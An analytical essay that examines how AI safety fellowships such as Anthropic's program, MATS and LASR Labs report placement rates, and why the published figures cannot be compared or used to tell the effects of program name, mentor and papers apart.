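Alumni can report the facts of their job search more reliably than they can explain why they were hired. They can usually remember how they first heard of a job, whether they knew anyone there, who agreed to give them a reference and at what stage they were rejected. A program could ask for these facts about every application, successful or not, and then ask employers which references they checked and whether anyone read the fellow's paper. Neither MATS survey appears to have done this. If a fellow credits a new skill and the hiring manager remembers a phone call from the mentor, both may be right, since the mentor may have called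 because the fellow had become so good.

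## Placement figures published by programs and employers

Many safety fellowships advertise the share of their fellows who now work in the field. A high share could come from the program's reputation, its mentors, its fellows' papers or its admitting people who would have been hired anyway. To choose between these explanations, readers would need to know which fellows got jobs, who supervised them and what they published, but programs usually publish only totals.

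### Papers and jobs at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are the easiest to interpret, because the same company runs the fellowship, supplies the mentors and does the hiring. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people in its first cohort, which was due to start in March 2025. It later reported that over 80% of that cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company full-time. If the cohort was the planned size, about five to seven people joined, and one hire more or fewer would have changed the rate by seven to ten percentage points.

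By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part in Anthropic's fellowship. Anthropic said that over 65% of fellows had published work from it, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. If all 200 had finished by then, 35% would be about 70 people, at least ten times as many as in the first cohort.

The 35% figure is for hires, but Anthropic's job listings give the share of fellows who received offers. In a listing with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic said over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. By May, it had changed this to 25–50%. Fellows can decline offers, so a 35% hiring rate could mean that Anthropic made offers to 35% of fellows and all of them accepted, or that it made offers to half and 70% accepted.

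The figure "over 40%" appears in one place as the share of fellows who joined and in another as the share who got offers. Both could be right if nearly everyone with an offer accepted, or someone at the company may have treated the two as the same.

The range of 25–50% suggests that the program's name isn't the only thing that affects who gets an offer. Every cohort had the same name on its CVs and mentors from the same company, yet fellows in one cohort may have been twice as likely to get an offer as fellows in another. Anthropic may have had more vacancies at some times than at others, or some cohorts may have been stronger. The difference could also easily be luck, since in a cohort of 12 it amounts to only three offers.

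The share of fellows with papers and the share who joined Anthropic have both fallen since the first cohort, but this doesn't show that fewer got jobs because fewer had papers. The first cohort's paper figure counts papers produced, while the later figure counts published work, and Anthropic's newest fellows have had little time to publish. The fall in the share who joined Anthropic, from 40% to 35%, is smaller than the change one person would make to the first cohort's share. The program has also grown from about a dozen people to more than 200 and probably admits a wider range of applicants, which could lower both shares even if papers played no part in Anthropic's hiring.

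The totals also don't show whether the fellows who published were the ones who got the jobs. Suppose that exactly 130 of 200 fellows published and 70 joined Anthropic. The 70 who joined could be the same 70 who didn't publish, or they could all have published. If 60 of them had published, Anthropic would have hired 46% of the fellows with publications and 14% of those without. If 45 had, the rates would be 35% and 36%, and publishing would seem to make no difference.

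Even a large gap in hiring rates between fellows who published and those who didn't would be hard to interpret, because better researchers are more likely both to publish and to get offers. Getting the job could also lead to the paper. A fellow who joins Anthropic still sees their coauthors every day and may find it easier to finish the work than one who leaves for another employer.

All of Anthropic's fellows have the company's name on their CVs and a mentor who works there, so neither fact can explain why it hired some fellows and not others, though what their mentors said about them could. It would be more useful to compare them with MATS fellows whose mentors work at Anthropic. If Anthropic hired both groups at similar rates, that would suggest that working with an Anthropic researcher mattered more than being in Anthropic's program. Neither Anthropic nor MATS has published these figures.

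### Why 35% and 80% can't be ranked

Independent programs count jobs anywhere in the field, so their figures are much higher than Anthropic's. If a host employer hired 35 of its 100 fellows and other safety employers hired another 45, the host could truthfully advertise a placement rate of either 35% or 80%. Anthropic says it has supported many more fellows in working on safety elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

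| Program | Published share | Which fellows it covers | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 35% | Past cohorts | Joining Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |
| MATS | 80% | Those who finished before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security |
| Astra, according to Constellation | Over 80% | First cohort | Working full-time in AI safety roles |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Previous cohorts | Having gone on to work in AI safety or security |

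The independent programs can't be ranked against each other either. Constellation counts only full-time roles and only Astra's first cohort, and doesn't say how many people were in it. LASR Labs counts everyone who has "gone on to" safety work, which could include people who have since left, and doesn't say how many alumni it has. Its 90% figure appears in both *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open*, which had a March deadline, and the call that closed in September. The share may not have changed in those six months, or LASR Labs may not have recalculated it.

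MATS's 80% figure leaves out anyone who finished after 2024, which is sensible because recent fellows may still be in the extension or finishing a degree. But most of the fellows counted started looking for work when both MATS and the safety job market were smaller, so someone applying now can't assume that the same share of their cohort will find safety work. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* omits this restriction and reports that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security.

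A placement rate can depend more on how safety work is defined than on which cohort is counted. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that of the 18 people who answered MATS's later survey of the extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. MATS could have advertised a rate of 83%. But ten of the 18 were doing independent research or PhDs, and MATS's lower count puts one person at a safety organization. Together they make 11, or 61% of the 18, so the full-time group may have included hardly anyone hired by a safety employer.

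The cohort shares in MATS's 2025 alumni survey imply that about 101 of the 106 respondents (95%) worked at AI safety organizations, but the accompanying text puts the share at 50–80% or more.

Half of the papers from LASR Labs' spring 2025 cohort got into NeurIPS. If the teams were about the same size, around half of the fellows had a paper there. LASR Labs doesn't give a placement rate for that cohort alone, but if 90% of it also found safety work, at least 40% of the cohort did so without a NeurIPS paper from the program. So a paper at a top conference probably isn't necessary, though it could still help someone get a better job or get one sooner. The fellows without NeurIPS papers may also have had papers accepted elsewhere.

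### Fellows who do another fellowship

*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, is the largest public analysis of fellows' placements. It draws on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine programs, including MATS, ERA and the governance fellowship GovAI. The nine don't include Astra, LASR Labs, SPAR or Anthropic's program.

Clay found that 72 people (11.1%) had done another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20.2% at ERA (17 of 84) and 6.9% at MATS (15 of 218), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. ERA's figure surprised Clay, because he considers the program about as prestigious and competitive as most of the others. He suggests that ERA may serve as an earlier step.

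The extension at MATS may be another reason. A MATS fellow who needs more time to finish a paper or find a job can get it without joining another program, so they wouldn't appear in Clay's count. An ERA fellow in the same position might have to apply elsewhere. If so, the two groups may be equally ready for a job after three months.

Clay thought that a rate of second fellowships above 10% didn't seem very efficient. One reader didn't see a problem, and compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate. Another wondered how many people do a second fellowship mainly for the money. The profiles don't show whether someone applied for jobs first, so there is no way to tell a fellow who turned down a job to work with a particular mentor from one who had 20 rejections.

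When fellows complete a second program before being hired, the first program's name and the mentor's reference may have influenced their selection for the second program rather than the hiring decision. In Clay's data, 33 of the 218 people from MATS (15.1%) had done a fellowship before it, and he found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR. If one of these people now works at a lab, both programs can include them in their placement rates. Adding up the programs' figures would therefore count some people twice, and the totals don't show which program helped them get the job.

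The true share who do another fellowship could be higher or lower than 11.1%. Some of the 647 were still on their first fellowship. Clay estimates that his data cover only a third to a half of all alumni, because not everyone lists their fellowship on LinkedIn. For example, he found 84 ERA fellows, while ERA says it has supported more than 200. A reader pointed out that people who leave the field may no longer mention a safety fellowship, and very senior people may remove it to avoid unwanted messages.

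Clay also roughly estimated that 80% of alumni across the nine programs were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He used AI tools and his own judgment to decide who counted, and asks readers to treat the result as a rough indication rather than a conclusion. In reply to a question, he estimated that about 30 fellows (4.5%) worked at frontier labs but not on their safety teams.

His 80% figure for the nine programs matches MATS's own, although MATS is one of the most prestigious of them. If a famous name greatly improved a fellow's chances of finding safety work, we might expect MATS to be well above the average. The match is only weak evidence against such an effect, because MATS supplies a third of the profiles and the programs prepare people for different jobs. A loose definition of safety work could also hide a real difference if, for example, MATS fellows more often get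 the jobs they most wanted while others do independent research or another fellowship.

### Whether fellows end up where their mentors work

No program appears to have published a table of each fellow's mentor, the mentor's employer at the time and the fellow's later employer. Such a table would be the most direct evidence on mentor ties. An outsider could compile part of it, because programs often name their mentors and many fellows list their jobs on LinkedIn. Clay suggests using his data to find out which programs send the most people to particular labs. Adding each fellow's mentor to that data would let researchers test whether the program or the mentor better predicted where fellows went.

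LASR Labs comes closest to reporting this link. It says many alumni have continued working with their supervisors or are doing safety research in PhD programs. It doesn't say how many are in each group, or whether "working with" a supervisor means having a job on their team or just writing another paper together.

LASR Labs says its alumni have gone to UK AISI, Apollo Research, Geodesic Research, the EU AI Act office, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving. Only UK AISI and Apollo are also listed as employers of its current and recent supervisors, so some alumni probably got jobs at places where no LASR supervisor worked. Several supervisors have come from Google DeepMind, which isn't among the alumni employers LASR Labs names. It would surely mention DeepMind if many alumni had gone there, so having a supervisor at a lab may not be enough to get hired there. This comparison is crude because neither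 list is complete and the supervisors of earlier cohorts may have worked elsewhere.

### People who nearly got in

Comparing fellows with near misses, the applicants who were good enough but for whom there wasn't room, would better show how much a fellowship changes careers. No program seems to have published such a comparison. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, many organizations group near misses with everyone else they reject and send them all the same letter.

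MATS could make this comparison because it has scores for its applicants. The 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026 are a better comparison group than the other rejected applicants, because mentors had ranked them. But a popular mentor's fifth choice may be a stronger researcher than another mentor's first. The best comparison would therefore be between people the same mentor had ranked close together, such as the last to get an offer and the first to miss out.

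MATS presumably gave some people on the waiting list a place when others declined. Leaving these people out of the comparison would skew it, because MATS would have made offers to the best people on the list first, and those left would be weaker. The usual solution is to compare everyone who got an initial offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they later did the fellowship. This understates the fellowship's effect, because some people in the second group also took part.

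Applicants who narrowly miss a place in one fellowship can also join other programs. Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of getting a safety job from 50% to 70%, and 40% of these applicants get an equally useful place elsewhere. Then 58% of them would end up in safety jobs, and comparing them with fellows would show an effect of 12 percentage points instead of 20. The smaller figure is still useful for deciding whether to fund one more place at MATS, but it understates the effect of fellowships in general.

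Some applicants who narrowly miss a place apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied before. MATS didn't ask on the application form when they had applied or how close they had come to getting in. It found that returning applicants did better than new ones, mainly because more of them got through the early stages, and recommended recording their previous results. Someone who narrowly misses a place in one round and gets one in the next may reach the same job a year later. A study should therefore record when people got their first safety job, not just whether they had one on a particular date.

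One cohort would be too small, so MATS would have to combine several rounds or pool its data with other programs. Even a large study of this kind would measure the effect of the fellowship as a whole, as an admissions lottery would. To separate the effects of the program's name, the mentor and the paper, MATS would need to record where both groups applied, how far they got and when. If fellows got more interviews at all employers soon after admission, that would suggest the program's name helped. An advantage only at the mentor's own employer would suggest the connection to the mentor helped.

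MATS already has some of this information. Its paper *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a tracker with 584 entries, which records how many papers fellows in five cohorts have published and how often other researchers cite them. MATS has linked these records to the fellows' applications. If it added each fellow's mentor, job applications and later employers, it could begin to compare the three explanations.

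MATS acknowledged in *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, that its understanding of its own impact was "more qualitative than it should be", although it directs tens of millions of dollars a year toward safety research. The analyst will decide what to record about fellows' careers and research, set a schedule for collecting it, and have evaluators check random samples. They will also try to estimate how much difference one more fellow or mentor makes. MATS says it judges its impact against what would have happened otherwise, not by raw counts of outcomes.

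According to the advertisement, the new data will come from automatic collection and from asking fellows, mentors and research managers. There is no mention of asking employers why they hired someone or following up with rejected applicants, though the analyst will have access to old admissions records and could use them to find applicants who were narrowly rejected. MATS wanted the analyst to start by December 1, 2026, and fellows can take more than a year to find a job, so a study that follows new applicants probably won't have results before 2028. A study of people who applied in earlier years could be much faster, since many of them have already found jobs or left the field.
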